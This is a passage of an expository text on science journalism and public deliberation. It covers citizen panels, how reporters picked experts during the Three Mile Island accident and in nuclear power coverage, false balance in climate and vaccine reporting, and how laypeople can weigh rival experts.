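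There is less evidence about how much panel members learned. In Cambridge it consists mainly of the opinions of scientists such as Wald, who said the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself". His opinion carries some weight because he disliked the board's conclusion, but testing the members' knowledge before and after their work would have provided better evidence.

### Steering, size and influence

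Critics object that whoever chooses the witnesses can steer the panel, a concern illustrated by the complaint about Harvard's speaker lists. Letting the panel choose its own witnesses helps, but people new to a subject do not know which witnesses they have overlooked. This mattered less in Cambridge, because well-informed local opponents of the research came forward themselves. Where one employer dominates a field, organisers may need to search for critics or let each side nominate witnesses.

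Panels are also small, so chance can leave out a minority, as it can with expert committees. A panel of 14 people drawn at random would miss a view held by one in twenty of the public about half the time. This is a serious objection to treating a panel's vote as a poll, but a weaker one to using its questions and reasons, since one member is enough to ask what happens when a technician falls ill. Several panels working separately, as in the American study, can also show whether a result depends on who was selected.

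The hardest objection to answer is that governments can ignore the result. In March 2004 the British government approved one genetically modified maize in principle but opposed the modified beet and oilseed rape it was considering. It relied heavily on field trials of how the crops affected wildlife. The trial results had come out the previous October, three months after the public meetings ended, so the participants had debated without the most important new evidence. Nobody can tell how much their views counted. The maize's maker soon withdrew it anyway, saying the government's conditions made it uneconomic.

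A government can also withdraw its support for citizen panels. Denmark ended public funding for its Board of Technology in 2011, and the board carried on as a private foundation.

The Cambridge council did not legally have to accept its board's advice. But it had suspended the research until the board reported, so the universities had a reason to cooperate and the councillors could not just ignore the report. A government that wants its citizens' advice to matter could do the same by postponing its decision until the panel has finished and the main evidence is available.

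## Which experts reporters quote

A reporter covering a breaking story often has only a few hours to find an expert, while a citizen panel may have months to find and question its witnesses. The reporter needs someone who knows the subject, can explain it in a sentence or two and is available before the deadline. An expert who has done this before is a safe choice, so one appearance leads to others. Press offices speed up the search by offering someone who is ready to talk, which gives a company or campaign group an advantage over a specialist who is busy teaching. A firm opinion also helps an expert get quoted, because "we don't know yet" rarely makes a good quotation, even when it is the most accurate answer.

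The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania began on Wednesday 28 March 1979, and by Saturday more than 300 reporters had arrived from out of town. Only a handful knew much about nuclear power. Nearly a quarter relied on a single expert. CBS used a radiologist who had come to check its crew's radiation badges and later checked their scripts too.

Hundreds of industry experts were staying in nearby motels, but the industry's trade association gave no interviews. Two prominent opponents of nuclear power held a press conference on Thursday and then left. Reporters therefore depended on the company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They soon stopped trusting the company, and the Commission did not assign a technical expert to answer their questions there until Monday night. In the week after the accident, ABC's evening news aired 39 interviews about it. Fifteen were with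 local residents, nine with politicians, nine with people from the Commission and three with the company. Only one was with a radiation expert.

On Saturday evening the Associated Press reported that a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor might explode, perhaps within two days. Its reporter had repeatedly checked the story with Commission officials, who confirmed it. The Commission's senior official at the site then said that an explosion was at least 12 days away. A month later, another official admitted that an explosion had never been possible, because the reactor was not producing the necessary oxygen. The reporter had been careful, but all his sources worked for the agency that had made the mistake. Reactor chemists already knew that extra hydrogen in the cooling water stops oxygen from building up, which is why operators add it. Calling one of these chemists might have been more useful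 than checking with the Commission again.

### Following the officials

W. Lance Bennett, in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), proposed that leading American news organisations "index" their coverage, matching the range of views they present to the range in mainstream government debate. They include outsiders' views mainly when powerful officials are already expressing the same views. Otherwise, outsiders tend to appear as protesters or lawbreakers, which makes them look less credible.

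Bennett, a political scientist, tested the idea on four years of *New York Times* coverage of US funding for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. He had earlier challenged NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw about El Salvador, which the network had almost stopped covering after Congress agreed on a policy. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress fell silent.

The democratic argument for indexing is that voters choose the government and need to know what it is debating. Bennett thought it generally reasonable for reporters to favour officials unless the officials ignored a stable majority of the public or seemed to be acting improperly. The argument is weaker for technical questions. Voters don't elect senators for their knowledge of reactor cooling, and all the senators may be relying on the same advisers, as they did when the Atomic Energy Commission employed most nuclear experts.

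It is also unclear how closely coverage would match official opinion if Bennett is right. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a study of reporting on a crisis between the United States and Libya, distinguishes a "proportional" version of the hypothesis from a "parametric" one. In the proportional version, a view held by a fifth of officials gets about a fifth of the space. In the parametric version, officials set only the outer limits of the debate, and a minority view within those limits could get half the space or more. The study also found that journalists seemed to seek out foreign sources for opinions against the dominant policy.

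### Counting the critics of nuclear power

Early coverage of nuclear power fits indexing well. *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (Gamson and Modigliani, 1989) examined television news, newsmagazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 onwards. It found that until about 1970 the media presented nuclear power as technological progress and rarely offered any other interpretation. The national press paid little attention when part of the core melted at a reactor near Detroit in 1966. At the time, the Atomic Energy Commission and the members of Congress who oversaw it still mostly agreed in public that the technology was worth having.

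Coverage of nuclear power then changed, and the political scientists Stanley Rothman and S. Robert Lichter measured how far it had moved from scientific opinion. They polled 1,000 scientists and engineers chosen at random from Who's Who listings. They summarised the results in *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?*, published in The Christian Science Monitor after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. The respondents endorsed the safety of American plants by about 6 to 1, and two-thirds said they would live near a reactor.

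The researchers also analysed major coverage of nuclear safety from 1970 to 1983. Among the "experts" in these stories, critics outnumbered supporters by more than 2 to 1 in newsmagazines and by 5 to 1 on television. Sixty per cent of the judgements on specific safety issues were negative. Negative coverage began before the Three Mile Island accident and increased afterwards.

Critics were outnumbered 6 to 1 in the poll but led 5 to 1 on television. If the people in the news had come from the same population as the poll, each critic would have been 30 times as likely as each supporter to appear on television, and at least 12 times as likely to appear in newsmagazines. Several smaller differences could combine to produce one this large. If critics were three times as willing to talk, reporters three times as likely to call them, and editors three times as likely to keep what they said, critics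 would be 27 times as likely to appear.

### Who counted as an expert?

But not all of the quoted experts belonged to the group that the researchers had polled. The article in The Christian Science Monitor named two people outside that group as typical critics: Edward Markey, a congressman, and Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose degree was in economics. Because some of the critics were politicians and campaigners, the factor of 30 cannot show how reporters chose among scientists. It does support the complaint that news stories gave viewers a poor idea of what most scientists thought.

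Scientists in general may also be the wrong group to compare with journalists, since a botanist in Who's Who may know nothing about reactors. Surveying only specialists widens the gap, though. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* (1994) reports that Lichter's research centre surveyed engineers, energy scientists and nuclear specialists. Between 69 and 82 per cent of each group favoured rapid nuclear development, compared with 24 per cent of science journalists. But the specialists were also more likely to work for the industry or the government programme, so a survey limited to them includes many people whose careers depend on reactors.

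Survey results also depend on the question asked. Bullock and Courtel, in *Using consensus messaging and social identity to influence perceptions about nuclear power*, cite a 2015 survey in which 65 per cent of scientists favoured building more nuclear plants. That is a clear majority, but less than 2 to 1 if everyone else was opposed. Someone can think existing plants are safe and still not want more, because they cost too much or because there is no agreed place to store their waste.

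A poll about safety in general is a poor standard for judging a story about a particular fault. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, supported nuclear power but distrusted the untested calculations for emergency cooling. A pollster would have correctly counted him as a supporter, and a researcher counting judgements in news stories could have correctly recorded his doubts as criticism. A reporter covering the hearings on emergency cooling had good reason to quote more doubts than a poll would suggest, because engineers inside the programme were raising them.

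*Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* (Rothman and Lichter, 1987) argued that journalists' ideologies influenced their coverage, and that this coverage was partly why the public misperceived scientists' views. The low support for nuclear power among science journalists fits this explanation but does not prove it. The centre's report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said that none of its findings proved deliberate slanting.

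The critics' own efforts may explain much of the difference. The article in The Christian Science Monitor reported that antinuclear scientists published in academic journals less often than their colleagues, but wrote about science policy for the general public far more often. They were also much more willing to go public with their views, so even a reporter with no opinion on reactors would have found critics easier to reach.

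### What reporters quoted at Three Mile Island

The best test of whether the press exaggerated the danger comes from the first week of the accident. A task force of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island analysed reports from television networks, wire services and major newspapers. Of the passages that were clearly alarming or reassuring, 60 per cent were reassuring, according to Power Magazine, although the task force had expected to find sensationalism. The figure was 73 per cent for technical statements, which excluded complaints about poor information and residents' general expressions of fear.

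This is compatible with the earlier count. Rothman and Lichter covered 13 years and asked which side an expert was on, while the task force covered one week and asked whether a statement was alarming. During that week, the company and the regulator were the main sources of technical information, and both wanted to prevent panic. Over the longer period, reporters and critics had time to find each other.

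A count of statements shows that the coverage was mostly reassuring, but people remember it as frightening. *Power Magazine* points out that frightened people notice negative information more. The count also gives a sentence on an inside page as much weight as a headline. *Time* magazine put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare", according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, and many people who saw that cover probably did not read the article.

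A large share of reassuring statements also does not show that the coverage was accurate. The President's Commission said it was not trying to assess how alarming the accident had really been. About half the core had melted while the company was insisting there was little to worry about, though the amount of radiation released was small. The task force was much more critical of how reporters explained that radiation, calling this coverage "abysmally inadequate" and comparing many reports to a baseball score without the team names. Readers might learn a number of millirems but not whether it was a dose per hour or a total, a problem that quoting one more supporter or critic would not have solved.

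### Supporters in government, critics in the news

Although critics dominated the news over the longer period, supporters held most positions of power over nuclear policy. In *Nuclear Power: The Decision Makers Speak* (1983), Robert Cohen, a researcher at Columbia University, and Lichter described a survey of the people they considered most influential. They sent questionnaires to 472 people in October 1980 and received 274 replies. Large majorities of regulators, financiers and outside experts favoured nuclear development. All 12 leaders of environmental and antinuclear groups who replied wanted to stop it at once.

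Ninety-five per cent of the outside experts supported nuclear power. But they included leading scientists at the Los Alamos and Brookhaven government laboratories and consultants at firms that served the industry. Many therefore belonged to the same expert community as the officials they advised.

The two groups also disagreed about what kind of expertise was relevant. Most decision makers thought technical and economic considerations should come first, while the activists put environmental, social and moral ones first. If the activists were right, a reporter covering whether to build a reactor needed to quote other people besides engineers. The activists' moral views were irrelevant, though, to a purely technical question such as whether a valve would work.

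About four in five of the members of Congress and committee staff who replied favoured nuclear development, although only 27 per cent of those approached did so. If coverage had followed the proportional version of indexing, supporters would have been quoted about four times as often as critics. On television, the ratio was closer to the reverse. The parametric version fits the coverage better, because a minority in Congress was enough to make criticism respectable. By 1986 Markey chaired a House subcommittee that oversaw nuclear regulation, so he was more than a lone dissenter. The number of critical hearings had also grown, which gave reporters official occasions to quote opponents.

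These two imbalances did not cancel each other out, because they affected different people. Officials seeking advice heard mostly from supporters, while people watching the evening news heard mostly from critics. Each side could therefore sincerely believe that the other controlled the debate.

The balance in press coverage can also reverse. Ainsworth (2026) describes how public discussion of nuclear power has shifted from catastrophic risk towards its use in cutting carbon emissions. When Wisconsin lifted its restrictions on new nuclear plants in 2016, reporters treated the change as minor, and professional communicators for politicians and the industry supplied nearly all the sources in newspaper stories.

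### Visible scientists

Scientists whom officials ignore can use the press to reach the public. In *The Visible Scientists* (1977), Rae Goodell studied researchers who had become famous this way, including the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the chemist Linus Pauling and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. She found that they tended to have a topical subject, controversial opinions, a colourful image, a gift for explaining things and an established scientific reputation. That reputation often came from work on a different subject.

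George Wald, one of the two critics who held the press conference near Three Mile Island, fits this description. He had won a Nobel Prize for research on vision and had opposed Harvard's recombinant DNA laboratory in 1976. The prize gave reporters a reason to quote him on reactors, but it did not show that he had contributory expertise in reactor safety. Visible scientists can still be useful when specialists are silent. A famous biologist who criticises a reactor risks less than an engineer who depends on its builder for work. The biologist may also persuade reporters to look for an engineer who shares the concern.

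### Science media centres

Scientists in Britain tried to make more specialists available to reporters after the dispute over genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, when many felt that campaigners had dominated the news while researchers stayed silent. The Science Media Centre opened in London in 2002 to help reporters find scientists quickly. When a story breaks, it asks experts for comments and sends them to newsrooms, often within hours. It also arranges briefings where reporters can question researchers.

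A dispute in September 2012 shows why speed matters. The French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats that had eaten a genetically modified maize. He had shown the paper in advance to selected journalists, on condition that they did not consult other scientists before publication. The Centre quickly sent out criticisms from other researchers, who said the experiment used small groups of rats from a strain that often develops tumours anyway. Without the Centre, reporters on deadline might have had only Séralini's account or a denial from the maize's maker. The journal retracted the paper the next year, over Séralini's objections.

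Critics object that a service like this can narrow the range of sources. The journalism lecturer Connie St Louis argued that it encourages reporters to pass on ready-made quotations instead of researching stories themselves. Andy Williams of Cardiff University, who studied coverage of embryos combining human and animal material, argued that the Centre had helped scientists campaigning to keep the research legal. Critics also point to its donors, who have included pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, though the Centre caps most donations to keep any one company from providing a large share of its income. Fiona Fox, its founding director, replied that reporters remain free to call anyone else and that more scientists in the news means better-informed coverage.

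The limit on donations deals with only part of the problem, because the funding of a whole field can influence who its leading experts are. If a similar centre in the United States had asked the best-known specialists in lead poisoning about Clair Patterson's paper in 1965, it would probably have sent reporters the views of Robert Kehoe and his colleagues, who were wrong despite being the most experienced people in the field. A centre could reduce this risk by listing each expert's funders beside the quotation and by asking people in neighbouring fields, which in 1965 would have meant other geochemists.

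### The pandemic

COVID-19 made a few scientists household names, such as Anthony Fauci in the United States and Christian Drosten in Germany. In *'Pandem-icons'* (2023), Marina Joubert and colleagues compared the most visible scientists of 2020 in 16 countries. These scientists largely fitted the pattern Goodell described, including in their public image and involvement in controversy. Unlike many of Goodell's scientists, they seldom commented outside their own fields.

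Officials were even more prominent. Claudia Mellado and colleagues (2021), in *Sourcing Pandemic News*, used software to count the sources in social media posts by major news outlets in seven countries, and found that political sources dominated. Bennett's hypothesis would predict this, and it was partly justified in a pandemic, because governments were deciding whether to close schools and borders. But a virologist's expertise covers only part of such a decision. Closing a school also affects children's learning and their parents' work, so a reporter who called the same trusted virologist every day would have lacked a good source on much of the policy.

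## False balance and its remedies

Reporters often try to be fair by giving both sides of a debate roughly equal attention. This suits an election, because voters decide the outcome and the main candidates have similar claims to be heard until they do. It works less well for a question such as whether burning coal warms the planet, because the answer does not depend on how many people believe it. If 97 out of 100 specialists agree and a reporter quotes one person from each side, each dissenter is about 32 times as likely to be quoted as each member of the majority.

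Balance also saves work, because a reporter without the time or training to test a claim can print the opposite claim beside it. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) cites earlier researchers who called balance "a surrogate for validity checks".

### Counting climate stories

Boykoff and Boykoff searched four leading American newspapers, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*, for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543 and sampled 636, of which 340 discussed whether humans were contributing to the warming. Of these 340, 53 per cent gave about equal attention to the idea that humans were contributing and the idea that natural fluctuations could explain all the warming. Another 35 per cent presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6 per cent presented only the human contribution, and 6 per cent emphasised doubts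 about it.

In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution to climate change. Balanced stories became the norm from 1990, as a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople became prominent and officials replaced scientists as the most-cited sources. Opponents of regulation saw balanced coverage as an opportunity. In a draft plan leaked in 1998, oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups proposed spending $600,000 on media relations and judging the plan's success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

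One weakness of the study is that it treats the scientific consensus as equally firm throughout the 15 years. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, said that natural variability could still account for the warming so far, and that unequivocal detection of a human effect was probably at least a decade away. By 2001 it considered greenhouse gases the likely cause of most of the warming of the previous 50 years. A balanced story about the cause of past warming was therefore much easier to defend in 1991 than in 2002.

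The study also counted balance as bias in stories about what to do. Of 367 such stories, 78 per cent gave similar attention to cautious, voluntary measures and to urgent, mandatory ones. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) agrees that newspapers had a false-balance problem, but objects that the study fails to separate scientific findings from judgments about what people ought to do. Climate scientists can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but how much to pay to prevent that warming depends partly on values, so the political rule of fairness suits that question better.

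Researchers still often cite the 53 per cent figure as if it described current coverage. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) updated the count in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, with help from one of the original researchers. They coded 4,856 articles from 17 newspapers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and found 2,662 that took a position on the causes of climate change.

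| How the article treated the human role | Boykoff and Boykoff: four US papers, 1988–2002 | McAllister and colleagues: 17 papers in five countries, 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Presented it as real or emphasised it | 41% | 90% |
| Gave both views roughly equal weight | 53% | 6% |
| Emphasised doubt or denied it | 6% | 4% |

The two counts are not exactly comparable, because the later one included letters and editorials, and an article could count as accurate just by taking human-caused warming for granted. But these differences are unlikely to explain such a large fall, and the three American papers in the later sample also had a false-balance rate of about 6 per cent. Coverage varied more between newspapers than between countries. In Canada, 97 per cent of the *Toronto Star*'s relevant articles were accurate, compared with 71 per cent of the *National Post*'s. Accuracy across all the papers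 was lowest in 2010, at 82 per cent, just after hackers published climate scientists' emails.

Opponents of climate policy now argue mostly about cost. *Climate change scepticism almost extinct from UK national press* (Tobitt, 2025) reports on a comparison of 303 British opinion pieces and editorials from 2013–14 and 2023–24. The share that questioned warming or the science behind it fell from a fifth to 5 per cent, while the share that opposed climate policies went from 23 to 24 per cent. According to Carbon Brief's *UK newspaper editorial opposition to climate action overtakes support for first time* (2026), 98 British newspaper editorials opposed climate action in 2025 and 46 supported it, but none of the 98 questioned the science.

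These counts cover only newspapers. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, monitored news programmes on 18 French television and radio channels throughout 2025 and found an average of 13 cases of climate misinformation a week.

### What balanced stories do to readers

Two experiments tested whether balanced stories mislead readers, using articles about a supposed link between vaccines and autism that most experts had long rejected. In *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), 320 undergraduates each read one of four randomly assigned articles: one with claims for and against the link, one with only claims for it, one with only claims against it, and one unrelated to health. Those who read the balanced article were less certain that vaccines were safe and less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

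Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, used a similar design with 327 people to study how the effect arose. Readers of the balanced article were more likely to think that medical experts were divided, and this belief statistically accounted for the link between the article and their doubts. But a balanced article also contains an argument that vaccines cause autism, so some of the effect may come from that argument rather than from the equal weight it was given.

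In September 2025, the US president warned pregnant women that paracetamol might cause autism. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* criticises news outlets for presenting his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid sides. It praises a *Nature* article that quoted several independent experts on the lack of evidence that the drug causes autism.

The obvious remedy is to tell readers how many experts are on each side. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested this under ideal conditions in an online experiment with 393 Americans, reported in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016). Each participant read one statement about economics and saw exactly how a panel of leading economists had divided over it. For example, 93 per cent of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules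 for cars, 5 per cent were uncertain and 2 per cent disagreed. The panel was more divided over whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs: 38 per cent agreed, 27 per cent were uncertain and 36 per cent disagreed. Some participants also read comments from two economists, one who agreed with the statement and one who disagreed.

The participants only had to judge how far the economists agreed. In one question, they estimated how likely two randomly chosen panel members were to share an opinion. They could work out the answer from the figures, which gave about 87 per cent for the carbon tax and 35 per cent for the minimum wage. Even so, people who had read the two comments saw less agreement on the issues where the economists nearly all agreed, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement on those issues to guide government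 policy. The comments made almost no difference to how people judged the issues where the economists were divided.

The effect was modest, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's ratings that other factors had not explained. In three earlier experiments, Koehler had given people the number of good, mixed and bad reviews a film had received, with or without excerpts from the best and worst reviews. The excerpts made people distinguish less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that critics disagreed about. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in the first two experiments and 0.6 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt before judging the film. News stories may therefore have a larger effect than his economics experiment did, because they usually give much more room to people's comments than to figures.

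### When weight-of-evidence reporting works

In three experiments on climate change, reading a contrarian view made people think that experts agreed less, even when the mainstream view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert (Imundo, 2021). More encouragingly, reminding readers of the broader consensus reduced the weight they gave to the contrarians, according to Northwestern University (2022), where one of the researchers worked.

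Imundo's and Koehler's findings are compatible. Imundo's experiments suggest that a statement of the consensus helps readers who see two opposing quotations. Koehler found that such quotations misled people even when they knew exactly how the experts were split. A weight-of-evidence statement therefore reduces the damage but may not remove it. Wording and presentation also matter. Koehler cites one study in which describing an expert as one of the few who disagreed did not fully correct the impression, and another in which figures worked better beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

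Correcting what people think experts believe may do little to change their own opinions. Rode (2021) describes the "gateway belief model", in which people first revise their estimate of how far experts agree, then their own beliefs, and finally their support for action. In an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, those told about the consensus on climate change improved their estimates of it by about half a standard deviation. Their own beliefs shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. Winning support for a policy is not a reporter's job, however, and the message did inform people about the state of expert opinion.

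Expert criticism doesn't always change readers' opinions either. *Public controversy and citizens' attitude formation about animal research* reports three experiments in which statements by critical experts had little or no effect on how people felt about using animals in research. Many readers may already have settled views on this subject, whereas few have thought much about carbon taxes.

Broadcasters have a harder task than newspapers because their audience can see or hear how many people are on each side. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) discusses inviting more guests from the majority side or warning the audience about false balance beforehand. Extra guests have a limited effect, since a programme with two scientists and one denier still makes 97 per cent agreement look like 67 per cent. What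 the scientists say also matters. In *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, Schmid and Betsch found across six experiments that leaving a denier unanswered made people less favourable to vaccination and similar behaviour. Giving the facts helped, and so did pointing out the denier's rhetorical tricks. Scientists who refuse to appear may therefore do harm if the programme goes ahead with the denier.

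### The BBC and Lord Lawson

The BBC's charter requires it to be impartial, so it has had to decide what impartiality means in science. In July 2011 its governing body, the BBC Trust, published a review by the geneticist Steve Jones. He thought most of the BBC's science coverage was good, but warned that the broadcaster applied its impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention, for example on climate change. The BBC then ran workshops on false balance for its journalists. In 2014 the Trust stressed that journalists should try to "establish where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and make this clear to audiences.

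The workshops did not solve the problem. In February 2014, after severe floods in England, the *Today* radio programme had Sir Brian Hoskins, a climate scientist, debate Lord Lawson, a former finance minister who ran a foundation opposed to climate policies. The BBC's complaints unit upheld a complaint that the programme had given Lawson's doubts the same weight as the science. In 2015 the Trust found another serious breach, in a radio programme that let critics of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, disparage climate science and did not explain the prevailing scientific view.

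Lawson returned to *Today* in August 2017 and said that the average world temperature had slightly declined over the previous ten years. The presenter did not challenge him, although 2014, 2015 and 2016 had each set a new record high. The complaints unit upheld a complaint about this interview too. In April 2018 Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, found that the BBC had broken its rule on accuracy.

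The 2014 ruling concerned how much weight the programme gave Lawson, and Ofcom's concerned false statements that went unchallenged. None of these rulings banned him from the air. He was a reasonable guest for a discussion of energy taxes, where his experience in government was relevant, but he had no contributory expertise in measuring temperatures.

In September 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they did not need to include outright deniers of climate change to be impartial, any more than they needed someone to deny the score of a football match. It added that sceptics could still join debates about the speed of warming or about policy. The comparison works for claims that anyone can look up, such as whether 2016 was a record year, but science has no equivalent of the referee who decides a football score. The closest thing to one on leaded petrol in 1965 was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory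 the industry paid for.

### Settled or merely dominant?

A reporter cannot redo the research but can find out how specialists came to agree. Useful questions are whether different methods give the same answer, whether researchers with different funders reach it, whether the specialists have made predictions that could have failed, and whether critics can see the data. The case for leaded petrol in 1965 was weak on all four points.

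By about 2000, thermometers on land and at sea, shrinking glaciers and temperatures in deep boreholes all showed that the Earth was warming. The upper atmosphere was cooling while the surface warmed, as scientists would expect from greenhouse gases, whereas a brighter sun should have warmed both. One important satellite record had seemed to conflict with this evidence, because John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville and Roy Spencer of NASA found little or no warming in its measurements of the lower atmosphere in the 1990s. Other scientists then discovered errors in the analysis, partly because the satellites had slowly lost height, and the corrected record showed warming. A reporter in 1997 therefore had good reason to quote Christy on the satellite data. That reason had largely gone by 2014, and McAllister and colleagues illustrate false balance with a story from that year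 that quotes him.

The evidence that engineered crops are safe to eat also comes from several sources, including animal feeding trials and chemical comparisons with ordinary crops. The National Academies' 2016 committee compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten the crops for about 20 years, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten far less of them. It found no pattern suggesting that the crops caused disease. This comparison would be weak evidence by itself because the populations differ in many other ways, but it did not depend on the companies' own tests.

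A research finding is especially informative when its funder had an interest in the opposite result. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the quality of the existing temperature records and compiled a new one, partly with money from a foundation set up by Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. In 2011 his team's results closely matched the records he had doubted. Seed companies paid for many of the safety studies on engineered crops, which is a reason for caution. But the European Union also spent about €200 million on research into the safety of genetically modified organisms between 2001 and 2010, even though several of its governments opposed the crops. That research found no greater risk than from conventional breeding. After Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats fed engineered maize, the EU also paid for a two-year study of rats fed the same maize, which found no harm.

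Climate scientists have also made predictions that could easily have failed. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA used a climate model to forecast that the world would cool by about half a degree Celsius before warming again, and it did. Predictions about engineered crops have a more mixed record. In 1997 scientists at Monsanto, which sold crops that tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, argued that weeds were unlikely to evolve resistance to it. Within four years, resistant horseweed was growing in soybean fields in Delaware. The Monsanto scientists' error about weeds does not mean they were wrong about whether the soybeans were safe to eat.

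Data was not always freely available in either field. Emails that hackers published in 2009 showed that climate scientists at the University of East Anglia had resisted requests for data. An independent inquiry criticised their lack of openness, but its team produced a similar temperature record from publicly available data in less than two days. Critics of engineered crops faced a more serious obstacle. In 2009 about two dozen insect specialists told American regulators that seed companies' contracts prevented independent research on many important questions.

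By the early 2000s, a reporter could reasonably have treated the human role in global warming as settled. By the mid-2010s, the same was nearly true of the safety of eating the genetically engineered crops then on sale. Those conclusions did not settle how fast the planet will warm, whether a new crop is safe, or who should own the seeds.

### Can the charge silence good critics?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* accused Boykoff and Boykoff of "making a case for censorship in favor of special interests". The institute campaigns against climate regulation, and Boykoff and Boykoff had called it an industry lobby group, but its objection deserves an answer. Anyone who calls a story falsely balanced has to judge where the evidence lies, and will probably ask the dominant experts. In 1965, those experts' judgment would have been a reason to leave out Clair Patterson,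 who was right about lead.

Newspapers have more recently made the mistake of treating an open question as settled. In February 2020 *The Washington Post* described the idea that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan as "debunked", although outsiders could not inspect the laboratory's records and there were few independent lines of evidence. The newspaper had to correct the article in 2021 because nobody had established where the virus came from. Also in February 2020, 27 scientists condemned such theories in a letter to *The Lancet*. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, ran an organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but the journal did not disclose this until 16 months later.

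Defenders of weight-of-evidence reporting reply that it keeps dissenters in the story and tells readers how much support they have. This answers the charge of censorship, but Koehler's results show that even a correctly labelled dissenter makes experts seem more divided than they are. Quoting dissenters is still worthwhile when the evidence comes mostly from one funder or critics cannot see the data. When several independent lines of evidence agree, a sentence describing the dissent may inform readers better than a pair of quotations. People with something to hide can also misuse the charge of censorship. In a book chapter quoted in The Nation (2025), Melissa Aronczyk and Maxwell Boykoff argue that politicians and influencers linked to disinformation try to present even fact-checking as censorship.

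Reporters can also judge dissenters by their predictions. In 1995 *The Washington Post* quoted Piers Corbyn, a weather forecaster, who said that by 2000 people would probably regard the theory of man-made warming as the century's biggest scientific gaffe. By 2000 the evidence for the theory had grown stronger, which gave reporters a good reason to stop consulting him. By contrast, other laboratories confirmed Patterson's claim about natural lead levels once they had learned to keep their samples clean.

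## How outsiders can judge and count experts

A reporter choosing between Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe in 1965 could not repeat their measurements. Most people who face rival experts can't check the claims either, so they have to judge the people making them.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that such an outsider may have:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how each responds to the other's
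- how many other experts agree with each side
- what other experts think of the rivals' competence, including their degrees and posts
- the rivals' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thought all five could help but that outsiders would often find the task daunting. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, was more optimistic, arguing that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust. Her ladder of expertise has eight rungs, from laypeople up to leaders of the field with major prizes. She would then check for signs of dishonesty, such as a conflict of interest or misleading use of data, and of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or ignoring objections. Finally, she would look for a consensus in reviews of the research, surveys of experts and statements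 by scientific bodies. She advised laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus and then accept it, even if a handful of scientists dissent.

Anderson tried her criteria on climate change and found nearly everything she needed through Wikipedia. But climate change was an easy case by 2011 because many people had already surveyed the experts and summarised their research. A town council considering a new product may find no such summary.

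### A dispute over a soil bacterium

Suppose a company wants to spread an engineered bacterium on the wheat fields around a town, so that farmers need less fertiliser. Hall, a microbiologist, says it will die out over the first winter. Lind, a soil ecologist, says it could survive for years in the wet ground by the river. The town's councillors must vote on the plan in six weeks, and none of them has studied either subject.

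At a public meeting, Lind asks whether the company tested the bacterium in wet soil. Hall replies fluently with results from 12 dry fields. A councillor who knows no biology can notice that he has not answered the question. Goldman thinks such exchanges can show who knows more, although he warns that a polished speaker may only seem better informed. But the councillor can spot only a failure to answer. If Hall had said that wet soil kills the bacterium faster, the councillor could not have told from his reply whether that was true.

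Hall has won prizes and leads his professional society, which puts him at the top of Anderson's ladder. Lind works outside Hall's field but has relevant knowledge, so she is four rungs lower. However, if the question belongs to soil ecology, she might be at the top. The ladder ranks people within a field but does not help the council choose the field. In 1965 it would have placed Kehoe far above Patterson if readers had taken the field to be toxicology instead of geochemistry.

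The company funds Hall's laboratory, and an association of organic farmers funds Lind's. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A gap this large is a reason to be wary of Hall, even though companies may have preferred to pay for studies of drugs they expected to do well. Checking who funds an expert is less helpful when both experts have interested sponsors, as Hall and Lind do. A bias that affects a whole field is also harder for outsiders to spot than one person's grant.

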